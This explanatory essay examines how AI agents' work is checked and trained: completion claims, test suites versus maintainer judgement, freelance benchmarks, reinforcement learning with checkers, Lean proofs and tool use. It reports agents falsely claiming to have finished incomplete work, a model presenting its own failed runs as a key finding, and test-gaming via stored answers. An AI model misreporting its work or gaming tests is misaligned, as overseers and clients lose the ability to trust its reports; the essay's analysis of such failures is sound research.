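When the agent claims to have finished a task, the probability that it has finished rises only from 70 to 79 percent. The agent almost always recognises its successes, but more than one in five of its claims are false.

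If the agent claimed success on every finished task, the probability that a claim is correct would still be only about 80 percent. If it instead claimed success on 10 percent of unfinished tasks rather than 60, the probability would rise to 96 percent. A claim of success is also less reliable when the tasks are harder. An agent that claims success at the original rates but finishes only 30 percent of its tasks is right in 40 percent of its claims.

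The same calculation explains the results from CodeActionBench. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness reported success after 98 and 97 percent of their successful attempts, respectively. But Opus failed more often and falsely reported success after a larger share of its failures. As a result, 95 percent of Astra's reports of success were true, compared with 73 percent of Opus's.

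### Would better perception help?

Some false reports come from misreading a picture. In one VIGIL episode, Doubao reported that a closed microwave was open. In the inspection tasks, the object is in view from the start. InternVL had it in view at the end of 86 percent of episodes but reported its state correctly in only 55 percent. Better perception would presumably correct many of these errors.

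It would help less with the file reviews, because an agent's context already contains a record of every file it has opened, and so the evidence against a false claim of complete review. When Smyth and colleagues told six models to delegate parts of the review to additional agents, most of the models completed more reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the final response was misleading in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

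### Training on completion claims

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which training could produce such claims. A grader that sees only the final report may reward a convincing claim as much as finished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward in every case, just as reaching the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun. The agent would report work it had not done only when the work became long or tedious.

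A simple calculation shows how much depends on the grader. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a claim of success that it accepts and detects a false claim with probability c, in which case it deducts k points. On a task that it has not finished, an agent earns on average

(1 − c) − ck

by claiming success. If the grader catches 20 percent of false claims and deducts nothing, a false claim earns 0.8 points on average, so an admission of failure has to earn more than that. But such a generous reward for admitting failure would leave little incentive to finish difficult work. If the grader catches 90 percent, an admission needs to earn only slightly more than 0.1. Alternatively, a grader that catches 20 percent can deduct 4 points for each false claim it detects, which brings the average reward for a false claim down to zero.

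According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their final responses were still misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete file reviews. This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, since nobody tested the same models without it.

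A model can evidently become much more honest in one kind of report and remain unreliable in another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's own documentation in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs.

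Some of the newest models also make the opposite error, reporting less progress than they have made. Wang and colleagues asked models in simulated telecom support to label each message to the customer with the current stage of the task. GPT-5.5 was right in at most 12 percent of messages sent while work was under way, usually because it named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra labelled all of these messages correctly once the researchers removed extra formatting around its labels, but it labelled only 48 percent of finished tasks as complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse on finished tasks than on tasks under way. These models may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be reasonable in real support work.

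### Independent checks

An agent's harness can also prevent it from stopping until a separate program has checked its work. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a version in which the agent must submit a certificate listing, for each required answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that produces it. The checker confirms that those results exist and concern the right object and period, then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. Someone else wrote the list of required answers, so the agent cannot change it.

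In 66 runs that Liu started with incomplete evidence, agents using an ordinary controller stopped without adequate support 40 times, while agents using the certificate never did. The certificate did not reduce the number of properly supported answers, which was 97 in 132 runs, compared with 92 under the ordinary controller. On average, it took about one more decision per run and cost an extra quarter of a cent. A language model that read the whole log and judged whether the agent could stop did worse than the certificate in both respects, allowing 18 unsupported stops and holding up 21 of 66 runs that were ready to finish.

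Language models can check claims better when given more specific instructions. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found in agents' reports. It caught 87 percent of unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60 percent when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims.

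A check is most useful when its errors are independent of the agent's. In the Bayes example, suppose a checker passes 98 percent of finished tasks and 10 percent of unfinished ones, whatever the agent has claimed. A claim that passes the check is right 97 percent of the time. But if the checker relies on the same misleading information as the agent, it may pass every false claim, and a claim that passes is still right only about 79 percent of the time.

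Independent checks have the strongest experimental support of the three remedies, although Liu's tasks were synthetic and had exact answers. They also make training on completion claims more practical, because a grader that catches more false claims can give a smaller reward for admitting failure. But Liu's checker establishes only that the recorded evidence supports the required answers. If a tool returned false information, the certificate can be valid even though the answer is wrong. The client may also reject work that passed every check because the list of requirements omitted something they care about.

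## Standards of acceptance that tests and examples do not contain

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked it to design a chart. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the model drew a cluttered chart with too much information to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one. A collection of finished charts shows what an organisation accepted, but it seldom includes the drafts that an editor sent back or the editor's reasons. Colleagues also often explain local conventions to one another without writing them down.

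### What accepted work leaves out

Suppose every chart that an office has published shares ten features, such as a white background, a source line and no more than three colours. Some of the ten are rules, and others are habits or coincidences. If the office's standard is a list of required features, it could be any selection from the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible standards. Another hundred charts with the same ten features would be consistent with all 1,024. A single rejected draft that lacked only the source line would show that the source line is a rule, which would cut the number of possible standards to 512. Decisions to accept or reject ten drafts, each lacking only one feature and each a different one, would identify the standard exactly.

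A learner can infer an office's standards better if it knows how people draw charts when no rules apply. If half of all ordinary charts lack a source line, the chance that ten in a row would all have one is about one in a thousand, so an office whose ten example charts all have one probably requires it. A model trained on millions of other charts can make this inference. The inference is harder for a quality such as clutter, because how much information is too much depends on what the chart is for.

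A rejection is more useful when the reason is recorded with it. If someone rejects a chart because "nobody can read this on a phone", that reason also applies to future charts that look nothing like the rejected one. People can supply some of the missing rejections by rating a system's own outputs, but a record of finished work contains neither the ratings nor the reasons.

### Three levels of acceptance

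The Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, includes a request to redesign a client's engagement ring. The client wanted to replace the rectangular stone with a marquise (a pointed oval) and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Both this kind of work and a repair to a program can succeed at three levels.

| Level | The ring | A software repair |
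|---|---|---|
| It passes a test | The model file opens and both pictures are there | The automated tests pass |
| It meets the stated request | The stone is a marquise and the rest matches the original | The reported fault is gone |
| The responsible person accepts it | The client would pay for it | The people who run the project add it to their code |

Claude Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models had, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls the design unprofessional because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, are simple and rounded. The request, as the Center summarises it, does not mention prongs, but a jeweller would know without being told that they matter.

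Work can also fail at a lower level and succeed at a higher one. For example, a repair may remove the fault and satisfy everyone on the project, yet fail a test that expects a function with a particular name. Passing at one level is therefore evidence that the work will pass at the next, but it doesn't guarantee this and isn't always required.

### Maintainers and code that passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from the history of 12 open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the repair. Its change counts as a success if it passes tests that the agent cannot see. In practice, the project's maintainers would also review the change and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

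In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, which together supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The AI changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, except that they could not run their usual automated checks and had to overlook any missing tests. Overlooking missing tests favoured the agents, since projects normally expect contributors to supply them.

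All 47 human changes were ones that the projects had merged years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. They rated the average human change as about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR corrected for this inconsistency by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent with 34 percent of its changes accepted therefore gets a corrected score of 50 percent. The correction is exact if maintainers accept 68 percent of the changes that deserve it and none of the others, because then

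observed acceptance rate = 0.68 × share of changes that deserve acceptance

If maintainers also accept some changes that don't deserve it, the corrected score is too generous to the agents.

On average, the agents' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58 percent and an acceptance rate of about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

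The figure of 68 percent is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The corrected gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55 percent and about 30 points if it were 81 percent, so its size is uncertain, but it does not disappear within that range.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last reason, code quality, clearly belongs to the third level of acceptance. A change that does not solve the problem fails the stated request, even if the tests did not detect the failure. The 24 points therefore reflect both weak tests and unwritten standards.

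The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures shifted from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. Much stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 have also appeared since, so the gap today may be quite different. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but this trend is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with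 a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### Valid solutions that fail

Tests can also be stricter than the people whose judgement they stand in for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company's o3 model had failed to solve any of these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of them.

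In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that a valid solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagramming tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

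In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the original repair to one mathematical function fixed three faults. The task description covered only the third, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed that fault and still failed the tests.

OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 percent of the 500. METR had maintainers look at 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, and found only one problem out of 27 on which a valid change had failed. OpenAI counted problems on which a valid solution could fail, while METR counted failed changes that maintainers would have accepted. These counts can differ because a change that fails a flawed test can also contain mistakes of its own.

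Flawed tests also make successes harder to interpret. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not call for. According to the model's written reasoning, the software's developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model met the unstated requirement because its training data included the project's later history, which would not help it with a new problem.

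OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict. Others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The human reviewers named this as the most common flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark.

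Both kinds of flaw have the same origin. The tests came from real projects, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change, and contributors and maintainers could settle missing details in long discussions. A benchmark that keeps the description, the accepted change and its tests discards much of that discussion. The tests then turn incidental features of one accepted solution into requirements, much as a learner might mistake an office's white backgrounds for a rule.

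### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

The alternative is to have people judge the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and input files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version.

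Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement, taking the majority view of three evaluators, who agreed 94.4 percent of the time. People can therefore apply an unwritten standard quite consistently, at least when most of the work is plainly bad. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI work improves.

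In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, now lists Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. Hinchcliffe, in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

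The models account for only part of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the early agents' limit as $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours. The July agents also worked with a separate critic agent that opened each deliverable, compared it with the brief and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

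### Does a missing standard block progress?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in just over a year. Scores should have stayed near zero if agents could not meet an unwritten standard that is missing from their data, so this strong version of the claim is wrong for this kind of work.

Many of the early failures were basic and had little to do with subtle standards. In the first evaluation, 17.6 percent of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7 percent were incomplete. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents could improve a great deal just by meeting the stated request. Professional conventions are also common in recorded data, and a model can learn what competent work looks like from a vast number of published designs and buildings.

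The scoring also makes progress look sudden. A client accepts or rejects a project as a whole, so one serious fault means rejection. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of acceptance is q¹⁰. An agent that meets 69 percent of requirements would have about 2.5 percent of its projects accepted. At 83 percent, acceptance would rise to about 16 percent, and at 92 percent, to 43 percent. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how steady improvement on parts of a job can produce a steep rise in finished jobs.

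The same arithmetic helps explain Epoch's results. Hong and colleagues tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and scored them against the criteria that apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study.

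Epoch's tasks depend more on local standards than those in the Remote Labor Index do. For the index, Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained enough information to do the work. They left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where people would normally find out what a particular client or colleague wants. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent on the index in November 2026. That same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither model nor any of four others met Epoch's standard for employees.

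Epoch's selection of tasks makes this record look slightly worse than it is. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Models can evidently meet some house standards. On this evidence, they are quickly coming to meet standards that are common across a profession, but are taking longer to meet those of a single organisation, especially where the work calls for judgement.

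### Optimising against a narrow test

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers want to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model and adjusted it until its average verdict on four earlier agents matched the human average of about 3 percent. It then tried the judge on newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
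|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. But its estimate of how much of their work clients would accept was two to three times too high. One project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect the geometry, which current agents do poorly.

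Nobody had trained GPT-5.5 to satisfy this judge. When developers do use an imperfect test to select or train a system, the errors grow, because the procedure favours any work that scores well, even if it does so for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a company uses a test suite to choose among an agent's attempts to write a program. Half of the attempts are good and score 90. Another 49 percent are poor and score 60. The remaining 1 percent contain stored answers to the test cases, so they score 100 but are useless for anything else. The company delivers the attempt with the highest score, and the client accepts only good programs. With n attempts, the client accepts the result if at least one is good and none contains stored answers, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

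| Attempts | Average score of the program delivered | Chance that the client accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 50% |
| 5 | 89.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 90.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 96.3 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | less than 0.01% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of five attempts helps a lot, because the tests do distinguish good programs from poor ones. Choosing from 100 attempts raises the score further, but the client would be better off with a single attempt picked at random. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. For example, a grader that rewards convincing reports can encourage false claims that the work is finished.

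A better test delays the decline. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the programs with stored answers and score them zero, the client accepts 90 percent of the results at 100 attempts, but the rate falls back to 37 percent at 1,000. How far a company can safely optimise depends on how rare the undetected failures are. As with other rare events, testing may not reveal this in advance.

METR's study cannot show whether this kind of optimisation caused the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements, because it compared finished models and did not vary how developers had trained them. Code quality did improve from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at least suggests that training for higher test scores need not make the untested qualities worse.

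### Standards that change as people work

Some standards are fixed. A computer can check whether a formal proof follows from its axioms, and the answer will be the same in fifty years. Many other standards change because the people who apply them find them inadequate. andreiski argues in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that this happens even in mathematics.

According to Euler's formula, a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula holds. But a solid shaped like a picture frame, with joints running diagonally across its corners, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how counterexamples like this led mathematicians to revise the theorem, its proof and the concept of a polyhedron together.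 A proof checker can confirm that the formula holds under a given definition, but mathematicians still have to decide which definition is worth having.

Literature has standards of this kind too. The canon, the set of works that critics treat as essential to a tradition, changed after feminist critics showed how literary institutions had excluded women writers. A system trained only on older reading lists would reproduce the older canon. andreiski argues that arguments, not just shifts in taste, changed the lists, so a system that learns from the arguments can use them to reason about new cases. Critics publish their arguments, so their reasons are easier to learn than an editor's reasons for turning down a chart.

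METR warns that software maintainers could also change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. For example, they might care less about verbose code if agents do most of the reading. After such a concept shift, relying on maintainers' decisions from 2025 would lead to wrong judgments about code quality, however many decisions were recorded.

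## Going beyond the record with checkable answers, tools and questions

A system can go beyond its recorded data if it can make new attempts and check which are right. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did this in the board game Go. It started with the rules and no human games, played against itself and learned from the results. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Shipper's claim that models know only about work already done does not fit such a system, because the games it learned from did not exist when its training began.

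### Attempts, verdicts and updates

Developers apply the same idea to language models with a set of questions and a checker, a program that decides whether an answer passes. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, describe a widely used version named GRPO. The model writes a group of G attempts at a question X. The checker gives each attempt Yᵢ a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Without some safeguards, the update is

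θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log P(Yᵢ | X), where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Moving the parameters along ∇ log P(Yᵢ | X) makes attempt Yᵢ more likely, and η sets the step size. Aᵢ is positive for attempts that did better than the group's average and negative for the others. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for moving far from its starting version.

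Suppose the question is 47 × 36. The model multiplies correctly 25 percent of the time and omits a carry the other 75 percent. Two of eight attempts give 1,692 and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the two correct attempts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If a single parameter controls the choice between the two methods and η is 1, this update raises the probability of the correct method from 25 to 34 percent. After five typical rounds it reaches 78 percent, without anyone showing the model a worked solution.

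If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in 10 percent of groups when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, but in 92 percent when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and language models get that ability largely from recorded text. Developers can also start with easier questions and move to harder ones as the model improves.

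### What a verdict adds

The botanist in the earlier example had 24 mushroom descriptions left to test. Each new laboratory test would halve the number of rules that fit the record, and 24 tests would leave only the true rule. A checker is useful for the same reason, since it can evaluate cases that the record does not contain.

A proof checker or a calculator can show whether a model's answer is correct, though it adds no facts about the outside world. The value of 47 × 36, for example, follows from the definition of multiplication, but the model may never have computed it. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding it. A person can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors takes longer.

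But a checker can mark birthdays right or wrong only if it has a list of them, and training against that list would just slowly copy it into the model. So a checker helps most where the right answer follows from rules, or where a computer can measure the result, such as a program's speed.

Each verdict also contains little information. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, and if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. An attempt may be thousands of tokens long, yet the verdict doesn't show which step was wrong. Training on verdicts therefore takes very many attempts and is practical mainly where checking takes few resources.

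A checker is also useful after training. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of including a solution, and a reliable checker will pick it out. With a flawed checker, more attempts can make the result worse, as happened with the stored answers in the previous section.

### Mathematics in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single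 prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what such a check establishes. OpenAI retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A sign error inside a complete Lean proof would normally stop the code from compiling.

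Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper says. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any proof of it.

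OpenAI's release includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that the company published some formalisations before they were complete. For difficult subjects, even reading the statement takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

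OpenAI announced a larger result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. In 2025, Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

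The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the field. Its key idea is a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day.

No training text could have contained this proof, because nobody had found one. Systems trained on a record can therefore do more than repeat or lightly rearrange past work, at least in mathematics. The models could still draw on recorded results, such as those of 2019 and 2025, and they started from a precise statement of the problem that mathematicians had spent decades refining.

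### Games without instructions

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that places an agent in an interactive environment with no stated rules or goal. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do and discover what solves the level, whereas in a mathematical problem it is at least told what counts as an answer.

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1 percent. OpenAI's models then improved quickly.

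| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

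The large difference between the two setups comes mostly from memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long sessions to fit the model's context. These two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

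An agent in a new game needs to produce its own record of what it has already tried. A harness that discards the agent's reasoning loses part of the data the agent has just collected. Constantin's title is only half right to credit the harness with GPT-6 Astra's score, because the standard scores also rose enormously during the year.

ARC-AGI-3 is still forgiving in some ways. The games are small, mistakes are harmless and the software confirms when the agent has completed a level. An agent that prescribes medicine or moves money can't learn the rules by trying things until something works.

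### How much training explains

The achievements are public, but much less is known about the training behind them. In its October announcement, OpenAI gave the computing cost, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but did not say how it had trained the model. It has described the training of earlier models in general terms. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* states that the company trained these two 2025 models to choose when and how to use tools.

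Reinforcement learning with checkers probably contributed to the mathematics results, since mathematics suits the method and it has improved mathematical reasoning in many published experiments. But the company may also have used more text, a larger network or better search at the time of use, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Lean's role is also unclear. The formal version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the original, so Lean may only have confirmed a proof that the model found without it.

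The ARC Prize competition offers better evidence about methods, because its winners publish their code. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with a score of 72.56 percent, using software that anyone can run offline. Faisal attributes the progress in the competition to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to the task it is given. A high score on unfamiliar games therefore doesn't require a secret training method, though it seems to require learning during the test.

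### Looking up what the record left out

Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do, but it does not supply facts such as what happened this morning. The system needs a source for those facts when it is used. If a tool provides the unrecorded fact u, the system can use P(y | x, u) instead of P(y | x), which averages over u, with no further training.

A model can use a web search to check a recent event, as Gemini 3 did before it finally accepted that the year was 2025. For a long calculation, it can use a short program. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from public utilities, write code to make a forecast, and draw a graph. A robot can turn its camera to check whether a lamp is on, and an assistant can ask which of two colleagues named Anna should receive a message.

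All of these methods depend on the fact being available somewhere. No search will reveal whether a refused borrower would have repaid a loan. The bank could learn about similar people by lending to a random selection of applicants, but this costs money and requires approval. A tool can also return wrong information, in which case the system confidently gives a wrong answer instead of averaging over the possibilities.

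### When to ask

Questions cost the user time, so a system shouldn't ask about everything. If q is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c is the cost of asking, a question is worthwhile when

q × L > c

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train "for Friday" without saying which Friday. A wrong ticket costs $50, and answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. If the agent is 70 percent sure of its guess, guessing costs $15 on average, so it should ask. If it is 99 percent sure, guessing costs 50 cents on average, so it should book the ticket without asking. This rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent's confidence is about right. An agent that is 99 percent sure but wrong 30 percent of the time will never ask, and will lose an average of $15 per booking.

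*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models can identify the right question to ask. Each problem lacked exactly one fact, and the model had to choose from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models of the time did well on school mathematics problems but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. Solving a problem and identifying the missing fact are therefore partly separate abilities, much like carrying out a task and recognizing when it is complete.

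In *QuestBench* the model was told that something was missing, but an agent in use has to detect this itself. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, removed details from software tasks and found that models struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones. When the models asked the user, the answers improved their work considerably. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the failure rates have probably changed.

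Developers could train a model to ask for missing facts by using problems with known answers. They would delete a fact from each problem, let the model question a simulated user who knows the fact, and use a checker to reward correct answers, subtracting a small penalty for each question. The result would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, who may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

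### Are agents the missing approach?

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a general argument about the use of tools. They observe that most research on distribution shift tries to adjust the model, either before release or when new inputs arrive. They argue that no such adjustment could enable a model to handle some inputs. For example, answering a question about yesterday's news requires information that is in neither the model's parameters nor the question. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires exact computation that they think a network can't reliably perform. They call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling.

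Their remedy is an agent that diagnoses whether and how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between different responses, can use a resource outside the model, and checks the result, returning to an earlier step if the check fails. A program that searches the web before every answer wouldn't qualify, because it neither diagnoses the input nor chooses how to respond.

The part of the argument about missing information is sound. It restates the identification problem for language models, and more training on old data can't solve that problem. The part about computation is weaker. Wang and colleagues rely on older experiments with networks that failed at long multiplication, and they acknowledge that their argument is a sketch rather than a rigorous proof. A model can also write out the steps of a long multiplication without any outside resource. A calculator needs less computation and is more reliable,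 but that is a practical advantage rather than an absolute limit on the model.

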